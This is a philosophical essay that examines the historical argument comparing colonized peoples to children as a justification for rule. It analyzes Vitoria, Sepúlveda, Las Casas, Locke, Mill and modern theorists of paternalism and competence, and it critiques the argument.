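# The Comparison of Colonized Peoples with Children as an Argument for Ruling Them

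## The argument and its premises

From the sixteenth century to the twentieth, Europeans who defended empire often compared the peoples they ruled, or meant to rule, with children. The comparison was sometimes only an insult, but it also served as an argument. Parents govern their children without asking permission, and nearly everyone thinks they are right to. The defenders reasoned that an advanced nation may likewise govern a people that has not yet grown up.

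The argument takes much of its vocabulary from family law. *Paternalism* means interfering with someone's choices, without their consent, for their own good. A father who takes bleach away from a toddler is acting paternalistically, as is a doctor who treats a competent adult against the patient's will. *Nonage*, or minority, is the period before a person is legally and morally entitled to run their own affairs. A *guardian* holds power on behalf of a *ward* during this period. *Tutelage* is rule over a person or a people that the ruler presents as preparation for self-rule, whether or not it actually prepares them.

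The argument lasted for centuries. In the 1530s the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria discussed whether his king might govern the peoples of the Americas as if they were infants. In 1859 the philosopher John Stuart Mill excluded societies he considered still in their nonage from his defence of individual liberty. In 1919 the Covenant of the League of Nations assigned the "tutelage" of peoples in former German and Ottoman territories to "advanced nations". The comparison also had practical effects. *Feral children* (Rollo, 2016) quotes the politician J. F. Lister, who in 1885 urged the Canadian House of Commons to reject a bill giving Indigenous people the vote on the grounds that they were "infants in the eye of the law".

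### Five premises

Few defenders of empire set the whole argument out in order. Put together from its parts, it runs like this:

1. Adults may rule children for the children's own good, because children lack, for now, the capacities that self-government needs.
2. This people lacks those capacities in the same way.
3. The lack is temporary, and guidance ends it.
4. The ruling power will use its position for the people's good.
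5. Those who have the capacities may therefore rule those who lack them.

Premises 2 and 3 are claims about a people and premise 4 is a prediction about its rulers, so historical evidence can count for or against all three. Without premise 3, the argument supports permanent subjection, which resembles slavery more than childhood. Without premise 4, the ruler has a guardian's power without the purpose of serving the ward's interests.

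Premise 5 differs from the premises above it because it derives a right to command from a fact about ability. A person could accept all the others and still reject it. The phrase "those who have the capacities" is also ambiguous. It could mean people with *threshold capacity*, who have enough ability to run their own affairs even if others have more, or people with *comparative superiority*, who have more ability than someone else. Ordinary guardianship depends on the threshold. A competent woman of thirty, for example, does not become her neighbour's ward because the neighbour is cleverer.

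### Vitoria's doubtful title

Vitoria's lecture, printed in English as *The First Relectio* under the spelling "Victoria", examines the "titles", or legal grounds, on which Spain might claim to rule in the Americas. He first asked whether the inhabitants owned their lands before the Spaniards came, or whether some defect of reason disqualified them. He answered that they were true owners because they had, "according to their kind, the use of reason", which he saw in their orderly polities, marriages, magistrates, laws, workshops and system of exchange. He blamed any apparent stupidity on a poor upbringing, and added that many peasants in Europe differed little from brutes.

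He also argued that small children can own things. A boy can suffer a wrong, so he has rights, and a ward's property belongs to the ward, not the guardian. A boy, unlike an animal, exists for his own sake. On this argument, even if a people were exactly like children, a conqueror would have no claim to their land or gold.

Vitoria then announced seven inadequate titles and "seven or eight" legitimate ones. He left the number open because he was unsure about the eighth, which used the comparison with children. After calling the seventh legitimate title the last, he raised the eighth and wrote, "I dare not affirm it at all, nor do I entirely condemn it."

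The argument for this extra title starts from reports that the inhabitants are barely intelligent and cannot run a proper state. If they all really lacked intelligence, the Spanish crown would be permitted, and even obliged, to govern them as if they were infants. To confirm this, Vitoria imagined an accident that killed every adult and left only boys and youths below the age of puberty. The king could surely take charge of them for as long as they stayed in that condition. If the parents are as dull as the reports claim, he could take charge of them too. The ground would be charity towards neighbours. Vitoria added the condition that the intervention must serve the welfare of the inhabitants "and not merely" the profit of the Spaniards, and he wrote that all the danger to the soul lay there.

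Rollo presents this passage as Vitoria's own basis for Spanish sovereignty and does not mention the disclaimer. This reading is hard to reconcile with the text. The line about infants applies only if the inhabitants have no proper laws, no magistrates and no artisans, as the doubtful title supposes, but earlier in the lecture Vitoria had said in his own voice that they had laws, magistrates and workshops. The most likely explanation is that he was setting out an argument other people made.

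Still, Vitoria did not oppose the argument. He granted that it had "some force". He had said earlier that "some right" to subject the inhabitants could rest on it, and he closed by saying that they were natural slaves of a sort and might "in part" be governed accordingly. He seems to have been undecided and not very consistent. Rollo's account of the lecture's overall conclusion is better supported, since Vitoria did think that Spain could lawfully gain power in other ways, for instance by war if the inhabitants shut out peaceful traders or missionaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Colonialism* describes the result as a rationalization for conquest, though a restrictive one.

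### Sepúlveda's ranking and Las Casas's reply

Around 1545 Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a priest and scholar with ties to the Spanish court, wrote *On the Just Causes for War against the Indians*, also known as *The Second Democrates*, a dialogue defending the conquest of the Americas. Its main speaker, Democrates, starts from the premise that the more perfect should rule the less perfect, as man rules woman, the adult rules the child and the father rules his children. In the same way, he argues, some men are by nature masters and others slaves, an idea Sepúlveda took from Aristotle. Democrates says the Indians are as inferior to the Spaniards as children are to adults or women to men, and he is tempted to say as apes are to men.

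Children are the only members of that list who outgrow their position in it. A woman does not mature into a man, nor an ape into a human being, so Sepúlveda's case hardly needs premise 3. He did expect Spanish rule to make the Indians civilized, but only "insofar as they are capable of becoming so". His case does need premise 5, in its comparative form.

In the longer excerpt in Columbia College's *The New World*, the other speaker, Leopold, asks whether a kingdom should go to the wisest brother when the lawful heir is less wise than his younger brothers. Democrates admits that, strictly speaking, it should, but he thinks the change is too dangerous to attempt, just as a doctor leaves a disorder alone when the cure might kill the patient. He does not apply the same caution to the rulers of Mexico, even though removing them took a war.

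Democrates is equally hard to persuade with facts. He knows that the Mexicans had planned cities, elected kings and trade, but says this proves only that they are not bears or monkeys. He would probably not have accepted any evidence of their maturity.

Sepúlveda's opponent was Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar and former bishop of Chiapa in Mexico. The two men argued their cases before a royal council at Valladolid in 1550 and 1551. Las Casas first attacked the word "barbarian", separating four uses of it in *Apologetic History of the Indies*. It could mean (1) anyone who behaves with savage cruelty, which he thought described the Spaniards, (2) peoples with no writing or with a foreign language, (3) those who live scattered in the wild without law or towns, and (4) all non-Christians. Aristotle's natural slaves, he argued, were the third kind. The Indians lacked European letters,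 but they had kings, judges and markets, and Peru had a census, public granaries and a mountain highway at least six hundred leagues long. Las Casas was an advocate and idealized the Indians, writing for example that Peruvian soldiers marched like friars in a procession. But even a much less flattering account would have refuted Sepúlveda, whose case required the Indians to be generally incapable.

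In another reply, Las Casas argued from history that any barbarism among the Indians was an accident of time and circumstance, and that Europeans had once been barbarous too. In *In Defense of the Indians* he cites the Roman-era historian Pompeius Trogus, who described the Spaniards as a wild people until the emperor Augustus conquered them. He asks whether this entitled the Romans to divide the Spaniards among themselves and work them to death in the mines, and whether Sepúlveda would have wanted the gospel brought to his own Córdoba in that way. Las Casas also noticed that many of the European witnesses arrived after the conquest had wrecked native government and killed most of the population, and that they took the disorder around them for the people's natural condition.

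Las Casas passed over a weakness in the Roman example. Trogus wrote that Augustus brought the Spaniards to a more civilized life by giving them laws, and a defender of empire could quote this as proof that conquest works. Rollo complains more broadly that Las Casas kept the scale from immature to mature societies and argued only that the Indians stood higher on it, or could climb it through education. This seems right about the historical reply, which challenges premise 2 but not premise 3, and perhaps even strengthens premise 3 a little.

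Las Casas had another argument, which does not depend on the scale. Even if the Indians were dull and unskilled, he argued, they would have no duty to submit to cleverer people, and "not even a truly wise man" could force them to without wronging them. He wrote in the *Apologetic History* that nature makes some people fit to govern, but that being fit for an office does not give a person that office. Otherwise every king would be the slave of any wiser man in his kingdom. Las Casas took this difficulty, which Democrates had avoided by appealing to prudence, as a reason to reject premise 5.

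The council never endorsed Sepúlveda's position, and the government banned his treatise, but the wars of expansion continued in the Americas and the Philippines.

### How an argument from analogy succeeds or fails

In an argument from analogy, people apply a judgment they already accept about one case to another case that shares the feature explaining that judgment. Here, the accepted judgment is that others may rule children because children temporarily lack certain capacities. Those who apply it to colonized peoples claim that they temporarily lack these capacities too.

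A resemblance between a colonized people and children supports foreign rule only if it is part of the reason parents may govern children. If a people, like small children, cannot read, that doesn't support foreign rule, because parents may also govern a twelve-year-old who reads well. The same test applies to differences. Children are short and the adults of Mexico were not, but this doesn't weaken the argument, because nobody thinks parental authority comes from height. A difference (a *disanalogy*) defeats the argument when it bears on the reason parents may govern children.

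Vitoria's example of the orphans is careful by this standard. Because the parents are dead, the king's authority over the children must rest on their need and incapacity rather than kinship. But the imagined accident also removes every other adult who might have looked after them, whereas the real peoples of the Americas had parents, elders and magistrates. If a stranger may take charge of orphans partly because nobody else is there to do it, the analogy fails at that point. A defender could answer that the living adults were also incompetent, but that repeats premise 2, which needs its own evidence.

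Las Casas challenged the comparison on different grounds at Valladolid, in written replies translated in *Contained Herein Is a Debate or Disputation* (Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes 2023). He had objected that war would make the Indians hate Christianity. Sepúlveda answered that a delirious patient also hates his doctor, and a mischievous boy the teacher who punishes him, but that this is no reason to stop the treatment or the lessons. Las Casas traced the comparison to letters by St Augustine and pointed out that Augustine was writing about heretics, who were already under the church's authority because they had been baptized. Since the Indians had not been baptized, he argued, the church had no more right to discipline them than to discipline anyone else's children.

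The drawback of this reply is that it allows the church to use force on heretics. But the reasoning also works without the theology. Even if a boy badly needs correcting, a passing stranger has no right to whip him, because authority over a child belongs to particular people. This objection does not depend on how intelligent the Indians were, so it would hold even if premise 2 were true.

Rollo thinks "analogy" is too weak a word for what the defenders of empire believed. He prefers *homology*, the biologist's term for parts that share a structure and an origin, like the human hand and the whale's flipper. He says Europeans held that children and "savage" peoples went through the same process, from an animal state to full humanity by way of education. That may well be true of many of them. It would make their claim bolder and easier to refute, because they would have to defend a theory of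 how societies grow. They would also still have to show that the likeness is relevant, since parts that share an origin, such as the hand and the flipper, can have different uses.

The reason anyone may rule a child determines which differences between a child and a people matter to the argument. Vitoria and Sepúlveda already disagreed about that reason. Vitoria justified ruling a child by the child's need, and Sepúlveda by the child's inferiority.

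## Why children may be ruled for their own good

Like Vitoria, the English philosopher John Locke thought that parents may rule a child because the child needs it. He set out the reasoning in *Of Paternal Power*, the sixth chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He was arguing against Sir Robert Filmer, who had claimed that kings inherit a father's unlimited power from Adam. Locke therefore had a political motive for limiting a father's power, and he defined the limits carefully.

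### Locke's conditions

Locke believed that people are naturally equal in the sense that nobody has a right to command anyone else. Talent or virtue may earn people respect, but it gives them no authority over others. Children are a temporary exception. Locke thought that being free means running one's own life within a law that protects one from other people, and that people can know this law only through reason. A small child can't know it yet, so someone else has to understand and choose for the child.

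Parents have power over their children because they must feed, protect and educate them, and could not do so without some authority to give orders. Locke called the arrangement "rather the privilege of children and duty of parents" than a parental prerogative. Most of the limits he placed on parental power follow from treating this duty as its basis.

Parents' power over their children is temporary. Locke compared it to swaddling clothes, which loosen as the child grows and finally drop off. It ends when the child becomes capable of knowing the law, which English law presumed at twenty-one and sometimes earlier. The same standard applies to everyone, so whatever made the father free will make his son free too. Even an infant king would need nurses and tutors, and if a father asked when his son would be of age, Locke's answer was "just when his monarch is of age to govern." A father therefore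 can't prolong his rule by holding his son to a higher standard than the country sets for its king.

Locke also denied that parents have power over a child's life, or over goods the child has earned or received from others. In his view, parents may discipline their children and, if the family is poor, make them work for their keep, but only a magistrate may make permanent laws and enforce them with death. He thought political and parental power had entirely different foundations. This is awkward for a defender of empire, because colonial governments made laws, collected taxes and hanged people. The defender could reply that a people, unlike a child, needs courts and laws, so its guardian must have a magistrate's powers. That may be true, but then something other than the comparison with parents has to justify those powers.

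Locke held that fathering a child does not alone give a man authority over it. A father who stops caring for his child loses his authority, and a man who takes in an abandoned child gains it. In support, Locke mentioned parts of America where couples often separate and the children stay with their mother, wholly under her care. Americans are the parents in this example, but it is only a passing remark and doesn't settle what Locke thought of American governments.

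Finally, a small child cannot hold a parent to account, so something else has to restrain the parent. Locke relied on affection, writing that God had made parents so tender towards their children that they are seldom too severe. This is probably the weakest part of his account, since some parents are cruel, and parental affection is no reason to trust anyone who lacks it. Locke did let others stand in for parents. A father could apprentice his son to a master, and if he died without naming a guardian, the law would supply one. These substitutes may feel no tenderness, but they can be made to answer to the father or to a court. More generally, then, Locke's condition would be that affection or supervision must restrain whoever holds the power.

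### Wards who never come of age

Locke knew that some people never reach the standard. He called them "lunatics and idiots", the ordinary terms of his time, and said they remain under the government of others for as long as they lack the understanding to govern themselves, which may be for life.

A defender of empire has to say whether a colonized people resembles adults who will never acquire reason or resembles children, because the two cases justify different kinds of rule. If the people resembles children, its rulers must prepare it for independence and then leave. If it resembles such adults, they may stay permanently, but they cannot defend their rule as an education.

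Temporary and lifelong guardianship also require different evidence. Every normal child starts out ignorant, so ignorance alone does not show what a person can become. To justify lifelong guardianship, a defender of colonial rule would have to find in most of a country's adults a defect that Locke placed outside "the ordinary course of Nature". Sepúlveda avoided choosing between the two kinds of guardianship by predicting that the Indians would become civilized as far as they were able. He could then promise improvement without committing Spain to leave.

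Hunt (2016), in *Locke on Equality*, finds two ideas of equality in Locke, one of which gives every human being rights to life, liberty and property regardless of rational capacity. On that reading, even a lifelong ward would own his land, so permanent incapacity would not entitle a conqueror to take it.

Some people need a guardian all their lives, so a child's future independence cannot be the only reason for guardianship. In *Disabling Intervention*, McDonough and Taylor (2021) criticize philosophers who justify paternalism in education by pupils' future autonomy, because this leaves out pupils with intellectual disabilities. Locke's account includes them because it bases guardianship on need. If a child can become independent, the guardian also has a duty to help the child do so.

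### Enough ability or more ability

A person needs only a minimum capacity to reason to meet Locke's standard, even if others reason better, and that minimum has to be low. Waldron (2010), in *The Democratic Intellect*, argues that Locke based equality on a rather modest capacity, the ability to form abstract ideas and reason with them. First Things' *Servants of One Sovereign Master*, a review of Waldron's work on Locke, explains why Locke needed a sharp line. Locke admitted that intellect comes in degrees, and even that some men differ more from other men than from some beasts. If people's treatment varied with their intellect, adults would fall into many ranks.

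In 1977 the philosopher Francis Schrag argued that no such line separates children from adults, at least anywhere near the usual age of majority. The ability to understand one's situation and weigh alternatives grows so gradually that it gives no better reason to draw the line at twenty-one than at eleven or thirty-one. Psychologists can test for more exact markers, such as the stage of abstract reasoning that Jean Piaget dated from about the age of twelve. But many adults may never reach that stage, and some who do still run their lives badly. Schrag asked why, if inexperience and poor foresight justify ruling children, an unusually farsighted minority couldn't rule everyone else.

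Schrag did not want that outcome. He recommended keeping a firm boundary because weakening it would be dangerous, and he conceded that the boundary might be a "noble lie" that everybody believes. Reed and Johnston (1980), in *Children's Liberation*, replied that human development is very obviously a continuum and that his worry about the lie was well founded. Schrag's solution is not much protection against empire, because people who stand to gain from moving the boundary have little reason to respect a convenient fiction.

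A better reply is that a continuous scale can contain an important point. *Treating like a child* (Schroeder 2020) gives the example of a shoe sole, which wears down slowly until a sock can poke through. *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (den Hartogh 2015) treats how much decision-making ability someone has as a matter of fact, and how much is enough as a moral judgment. Making that judgment openly is not lying. Schrag could still say that nobody has shown why "enough" falls near twenty-one, and he may be right. He himself thought there was a good case for fourteen or fifteen. But lowering the line makes it harder to place adults beneath it.

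One form of Schrag's worry survives. As den Hartogh notes, competence depends on the task, so someone may be able to decide about their diet but not about managing an estate. An able person can therefore fall below the threshold because the task has become harder. A conqueror who replaces a country's laws, taxes and language of business can push most of its inhabitants below the threshold at once, and then offer to guide them. Their need for help would not show that they had been unfit to govern themselves before the conquest.

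### What children lack

In *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), Tamar Schapiro doubts that skill at making decisions is the right test of whether children may be ruled. She distinguishes the argument that children may be ruled because they choose badly (the *proficiency argument*) from the argument that they may be ruled because their choices are not yet fully their own (the *attributability argument*).

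To counter the proficiency argument, Schapiro cites Howard Cohen, who defended equal rights for children. Cohen agreed that children choose badly, but he compared them to adults with complicated finances, who need an adviser and may ignore the advice. He thought more skilled people may offer help but not impose it. Schapiro accepts this principle for adults. An illiterate adult may turn down reading lessons, while a child has to go to school. So she needs a difference between children and adults that is more fundamental than skill.

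Schapiro compares childhood with severe depression. If a depressed friend decides to quit a job she normally enjoys, you might be justified in tricking her into staying away from the office that day, because she is not herself. Schapiro suggests that a child is not yet herself. Following Immanuel Kant, she argues that human beings cannot live by instinct alone, as other animals do, and have to work out their own principles. Until a child has done so, she has no settled point of view for others to overrule.

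Schapiro calls this condition a "predicament". PLATO, an organization that promotes philosophy in schools, summarizes her view in *what is a child*. In her view, children escape the predicament partly by trying on different selves in play, and adults have a duty to help them out of it. PLATO doubts that her definition of an adult fits our ordinary judgments about who is one. *Unfinished Adults and Defective Children* (Gheaus 2015) places Schapiro in a tradition, going back to Aristotle, that regards children as unfinished adults.

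Schapiro's account makes the colonial comparison much harder to defend. A missionary who complains that a people clings to its own gods and customs is describing adults with settled principles. On her view, holding principles he thinks are wrong does not make them like children.

But Schapiro's account has trouble separating children from some adults. She describes adolescents as people "in search of themselves", and Schroeder points out that this also describes many people in their twenties and forty-something technology executives in a midlife crisis. Schapiro can reply that people gain authority over one area of life at a time, but this doesn't obviously exempt the executives from being treated as children. Schroeder adds that a fact about the child alone can't explain why her parents may send her to bed and a stranger may not.

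Schroeder himself thinks that paternalism means treating someone as if you were their parent, and that it is wrong when you don't stand in the right relationship to them. Parents have what he calls a committed, forward-looking relationship of influence, meaning that they expect to keep shaping the child for years and have undertaken to do so. When his seven-year-old daughter asked him to help her write a book, he pressed her to keep at it, and later she pressed him. He thinks this kind of pressure can respect a child's autonomy by helping to form the person whose ambition it becomes. He admits that it is a gamble. Earl Woods, who trained his son Tiger in golf from before the age of two, may have succeeded where a thousand other golfing fathers may have failed.

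This explains Las Casas's point that being right about a child's faults gives a stranger no authority to punish him. But a defender of empire could reply that an imperial government, too, was committed for the long term and intended to shape the people it ruled. Schroeder's case against a paternalistic state depends on the premise that a state does not, or should not, have this kind of relationship with each of its citizens. This premise is even more plausible for a distant empire, whose officials knew hardly any of their subjects. In any case, influence over people cannot be enough to justify ruling them, or conquest would justify itself. Schroeder accepts that parents can do wrong even when their influence succeeds, for instance by raising children to be happy with their place in a racial hierarchy.

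### What a guardian must leave open

In 1980 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that children have a "right to an open future". Adults hold some rights that a child cannot use yet, such as freedom of religion. Feinberg called these *rights-in-trust* and thought that others must save them for the child. A two-month-old baby cannot walk down the street, but anyone who cut off her legs would violate, in advance, her right to do so.

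Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), argues that this example proves less than it seems to. Cutting off a baby's legs is an assault on her now, whatever she might have done later. Her future right to make a choice also doesn't imply that nobody may make it for her today, because respecting autonomy means respecting the decisions people make at the time, and a baby can't yet make any. Millum also rejects the demand that parents keep as many options open as possible. He thinks a right to some reasonable range of options is more plausible, but Feinberg gives no way of working out which options that range should include.

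These objections do not refute the weaker principle that children have a claim to develop the capacities they will need to run their own lives. Millum says hardly any philosopher disputes it. Under this principle, a guardian whose authority depends on a ward's incapacity must not preserve that incapacity in order to keep his authority.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a girl of fifteen reasons better than both of her parents. If comparative superiority gave people authority, she would have authority over them. On a threshold view she has no such authority, but she may have a good claim to be free of theirs. The law will usually make her wait for that freedom, because it sets age limits that apply to everyone. Scott's *The Legal Construction of Childhood* describes how these limits differ for different purposes. The wait may be unjust to her, but it ends at an age known in advance.

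Guardianship need not be temporary, though it must end if the incapacity does. Almost everyone accepts that an adult with advanced dementia needs a guardian, even though recovery is unlikely. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, argue that even here the ward may keep some authority. They discuss Donna Rayhons, an Iowa woman with severe dementia who was still visibly happy when her husband visited. In their view, giving consent requires only the capacity to value something, which she may have kept. A claim against paternalistic interference requires the more demanding capacity to be responsible for one's actions, which she had probably lost. Her carers could therefore step in if intimacy with her husband left her distressed, but they should take her wishes seriously. A ruler who disregards whatever his subjects want would exceed a guardian's authority even if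 they were as impaired as she was.

A reckless but competent adult, such as a man who gambles away his savings and refuses all advice, is a different case. Den Hartogh observes that authority over one's own life matters mainly when others think one is making a mistake, since nobody needs authority to have a plainly correct decision respected. Bromwich and Millum add that the man can take responsibility for the harm he does to himself, and that others should then normally disregard that harm.

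Scholars disagree about how far this goes. Den Hartogh thinks that the gravity of the harm should count alongside the person's ability, so no single threshold settles the matter. Bromwich and Millum object to requiring more ability for riskier decisions, because a dangerous decision can be simple. A patient with a mild cognitive impairment may understand that an appendix operation will save her life, yet be unable to follow the pros and cons of a fairly safe X-ray. They still allow that a minor interference might be justified if it prevents grave harm to a competent adult. On either view, other people might be entitled to block one disastrous decision, but not to take over the gambler's affairs. Similarly, a record of bad government does not show that a people is in its childhood.

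Anyone who claims a parent's authority over another person, or over a people, therefore has to show that:

1. **Incapacity:** the ward falls below the threshold for running their own affairs, and is not merely less able than the guardian.
2. **Equal standard:** the threshold is the same one that the guardian's own people have to meet.
3. **Duty:** the power comes from a duty to care for the ward, and goes no further than that duty requires.
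4. **Ending:** the power ends when the incapacity does, and if the ward can develop, the guardian helps them to.
5. **Limits:** the ward's life and property stay out of the guardian's reach.
6. **Forfeiture:** a guardian who stops caring for the ward loses the power.
7. **Restraint:** affection or outside supervision keeps the guardian from abusing it.
8. **Standing:** a relationship or a proper appointment gives the task to this guardian rather than to any capable stranger.

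## Mill's extension of the argument to whole societies

John Stuart Mill was one of the firmest defenders of a competent adult's freedom to be reckless. In *On Liberty*, he argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good is never a sufficient reason. Friends may warn a gambler, argue with him and plead with him, but they may not force him to stop. Because the rule is so strict, it matters a great deal who counts as an adult, and Mill addressed that question in the next paragraph of the book.

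Mill first excluded children and young people below the legal age from his principle of liberty, because he thought people who still need looking after must be protected from their own actions as well as from other people's. He excluded societies "in which the race itself may be considered as in its nonage" "for the same reason". By "race" he meant a people, and he did not think the condition was hereditary. He had direct experience of colonial government from working roughly half his life for the East India Company, which governed much of India until 1858.

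Mill's reason for despotism over some societies differs somewhat from the reason for ruling children, who need protection from themselves. He wrote that the early obstacles to a society's progress are so great that there is seldom any choice of means for overcoming them. A toddler left alone may drink bleach, but a society left alone may simply stay as it is, with its adults farming, trading and raising children as competently as their grandparents did. Protecting those adults from themselves would require little of a ruler, whereas improving them could take centuries. A defender of Mill can rightly reply that parents also educate their children, but a small child has no settled way of life for the education to displace.

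### What Mill required of a despot

In *On Liberty*, Mill called despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" on three conditions:

1. The ruler must aim at the people's improvement.
2. The ruler's methods must actually bring that improvement about.
3. Compulsion for the people's own good must stop once conviction and persuasion can guide them to improve.

The third condition sets a threshold that people pass once they can learn from free and equal discussion, however much wiser their ruler may be. Sepúlveda's ranking of peoples by excellence had no such threshold. Mill believed that all the nations he was concerned with in the book had passed it long ago, but it is harder to say how anyone should judge when another people has done so.

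The second condition requires a despot to succeed in improving the people, so one who sincerely tries and fails was never justified. But nobody can apply this test until the results are known, which may take generations. In the meantime, the subjects have to obey a ruler whose right to rule is still unproved.

Mill also allowed a ruler "full of the spirit of improvement" to use "any expedients" that would achieve what might otherwise be unattainable. Locke had denied parents power over a child's life and property. Mill could accept such limits only if they were useful, because he argued only from utility and not from abstract rights. By utility he meant people's permanent interests as beings capable of progress.

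### The government of leading-strings

Two years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill explained what the despot was supposed to teach. In the second chapter he judged a government above all by whether it helped its people take their next step, so he thought peoples at different stages needed different governments. He traced a path from what he called savage independence, through slavery, to government by law.

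Mill described people in what he called savage independence as living for themselves and submitting to outside control only now and then. He thought they had to learn to obey before they could make any other progress, so their government had to be nearly or wholly despotic. A popular government would depend on their agreeing to restrain themselves, which they had not learned to do. They also had to get used to steady, unexciting work, and Mill suggested that even slavery might once have helped by forcing people into it. He allowed this excuse only for a very early state of society. A civilized nation has other ways of teaching, he wrote, and slavery so corrupts the masters that adopting it in modern times would be "a relapse into worse than barbarism".

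In Mill's account, a slave has learned to obey orders but not rules, and works only while someone he fears stands over him. Mill thought more despotism would only confirm this habit, but that people in this condition could not run their own government either, unless they were unusually energetic. He prescribed a "parental despotism or aristocracy" that has enough force to make people follow general rules, seldom uses it, and leaves them to manage the details of their own work. He called this "the government of leading-strings", after the straps adults used to hold up toddlers learning to walk, and considered it permissible only as a way of gradually training the people to walk alone.

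Mill's examples were the Incas of Peru and the Jesuit missions in Paraguay, which are odd choices. Las Casas had used the Incas' highway and granaries to show that Peru could govern itself without Europeans. Neither arrangement ended with the people managing without paternal rule, since the Spaniards destroyed the Inca state and expelled the Jesuits from the missions.

Mill knew that a people could be kept in leading-strings permanently. He thought the priests of Egypt and the "paternal despotism of China" had brought their peoples forward to a certain point and then halted them, because the institutions that produced this progress left no room for mental liberty or individuality. He believed the ancient Jews escaped this because their prophets could denounce both kings and priests. His history is crude, especially on China, but it led him to the demanding rule that a government must not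 carry a people through one stage in a way that makes it unfit for the next.

### The all-seeing despot

In the third chapter, Mill attacks the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He supposes that the despot has good laws, honest officials and the ability to oversee every department in every district. Even then, he says, the country would consist of one man of "superhuman mental activity" running the affairs of "a mentally passive people".

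Mill argues that a few scholars enjoy thinking for its own sake, but most people take the trouble only when their conclusions might have some practical effect. Under a despot, their conclusions about public affairs have no effect, so they stop forming any and keep their intelligence for private business. Their sympathies also shrink, because people who have nothing to do for their country do not come to care about it.

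Mill even thought that in a fairly advanced country a good despot does more harm than a bad one. A bad despot may leave people alone once he has satisfied his own appetites, while a good one insists on making them manage their own affairs better than they know how to. Mill blamed the mild rule of Augustus for leaving the Romans too spiritless to rebel against his harsher successor, Tiberius.

A despot might try to avoid these problems by allowing a free press, local self-government and elected councils. Mill argued that the people will then form their own opinions, and sooner or later most of them will oppose something he does. If he gives way, he has become a constitutional king. If he refuses, he must either crush the opposition or live in a permanent conflict that he will eventually lose. Educating the people leads to the same result, because any education that makes them more than machines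 makes them want control of their own actions. Mill's example was the leaders of eighteenth-century French philosophy, who had gone to Jesuit schools.

### Whether the two chapters agree

Mill avoids outright contradiction by qualifying his claims. In the third chapter he makes an exception for temporary dictators who use their power to remove obstacles to freedom, as he thought Solon had done in Athens. His claim that good despots are worse than bad ones applies only to countries "at all advanced in civilization". The second chapter concerns peoples he considered less advanced, and there too he wanted despotism to end.

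But Mill's explanation of the harm has nothing to do with how advanced a people is. If people grow passive because they have no say in public affairs, this should happen in a poor village as well as in Rome. Mill himself applied the explanation to less advanced peoples, writing that a nation that has never risen above "the condition of an Oriental people" will go on stagnating there under a good despot. Many of the peoples for whom he recommended despotism were of this kind.

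Mill has a reasonable answer for savage independence. If some people had no habit of obeying a common authority, an absolute ruler could teach them to obey, because obedience doesn't require the initiative that absolute rule weakens. Slavery is harder to deal with, because people in that condition already know how to obey. They lack the ability to act without orders, and a despot is badly placed to teach it. This case also mattered most in practice, because Mill, as Tunick (2006) points out in *Tolerant Imperialism*, classed the peoples of Asia as slaves to despots rather than as savages.

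Mill's solution is for the despot to give up power gradually. Under leading-strings, people already follow general rules and make some decisions themselves. Mill adds two more steps in the fourth chapter. A central ruler can side with the oppressed against local lords, as he thought the French kings had done with the serfs, and so encourage people to resist tyranny. The ruler can also consult representatives without letting them control him, which accustoms people to thinking about the whole country. The conflict Mill predicted between a despot and public opinion would then be a sign that the training had worked.

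On this reading, the two chapters are consistent, but they justify much less than most defenders of empire wanted. A despot is legitimate only while he is handing over power. If he manages everything well himself while waiting for his subjects to become fit for responsibility, he is probably causing the passivity he gives as his reason for waiting.

Mill also had to explain why the despot should be a foreigner, since the two rulers he had named in *On Liberty*, Akbar and Charlemagne, were not colonial governors, and Akbar had been emperor in India itself. He answered that rulers usually share their people's weaknesses and that monarchs of genius are rare accidents, whereas foreigners may come from a more advanced society. Subjection to such foreigners, he wrote, is "often of the greatest advantage to a people". He therefore used threshold capacity to decide whether a people needs a despot,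 and comparative superiority to help decide who the despot should be.

### The dispute over Mill's imperialism

The political theorist Uday Mehta, in *Liberalism and Empire*, treats childhood as a constant in liberal justifications of empire. He argues that British liberals' assumptions about reason and historical progress led them to support empire, because they could see an unfamiliar society such as India only as backward or infantile. The Theopolis Institute quotes his remark that liberals including Mill and his father James endorsed empire "on account of their reforming schemes". Tunick reports that Mehta also objects that Mill treated Indian life as provisional, awaiting correction by enlightened guides, although Indians were already at home in their own traditions.

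The nonage passage supports Mehta well. Immediately after his most uncompromising statement of individual liberty, Mill excluded whole peoples from it by comparing them to children. But every liberal has to make some exception for young children. It becomes an argument for empire only when someone extends it to whole societies of adults, which liberal principles don't require. Mill's own attack on the good despot provides liberal reasons against doing so. Mehta's evidence shows that liberals reached the argument easily, but it is less clear evidence that they were bound to reach it.

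Bhikhu Parekh makes the related charge that Mill was willing to use violence to impose a single vision of the good life. Tunick replies that Mill was a "tolerant imperialist". He argues that by civilizing a people Mill meant establishing the rule of law and the kind of cooperation that protects people from famine and disease, not turning Indians into Englishmen. In 1836, for instance, Mill drafted a despatch supporting colleges that taught India's classical languages. This put him at odds with the historian and official Thomas Macaulay, who thought a single shelf of a good European library was worth the whole literature of India and Arabia.

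Tunick also shows that Mill blamed institutions, not biology, for what he saw as national failings. Mill thought the Irish worked as hard as anyone once they escaped their system of land tenure. In 1866 James Hunt, founder of the Anthropological Society of London, attacked him for refusing to believe in innate racial differences. Mill could therefore accept premise 3, that the lack is temporary, and he expected Indians to govern themselves one day, though not soon.

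Tunick is less convincing when he relies on Mill's remark in *On Liberty* that no community has a right to force another to be civilized, which he takes to cover India. Mill was discussing the Mormons, and Chiu and Taylor observe in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (2011) that Mill considered them open to persuasion, which is why he told their critics to send missionaries. Chiu and Taylor's reading fits the nonage passage better. In Tunick's reading, Mill rejects enslavement, arbitrary punishment and forced assimilation but still allows "pedagogical coercion" and government without consent. Tunick accepts that any such imposition ultimately depends on force.

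Parekh would object even to that much, because he thinks demands for change must come from within a society. Tunick suggests Mill would have answered that India's earlier despots had already taken away its self-determination. This is a weak defence of British rule, because a guardian's cruelty to an orphan is a reason to remove him but does not give whoever removes him a right to the orphan.

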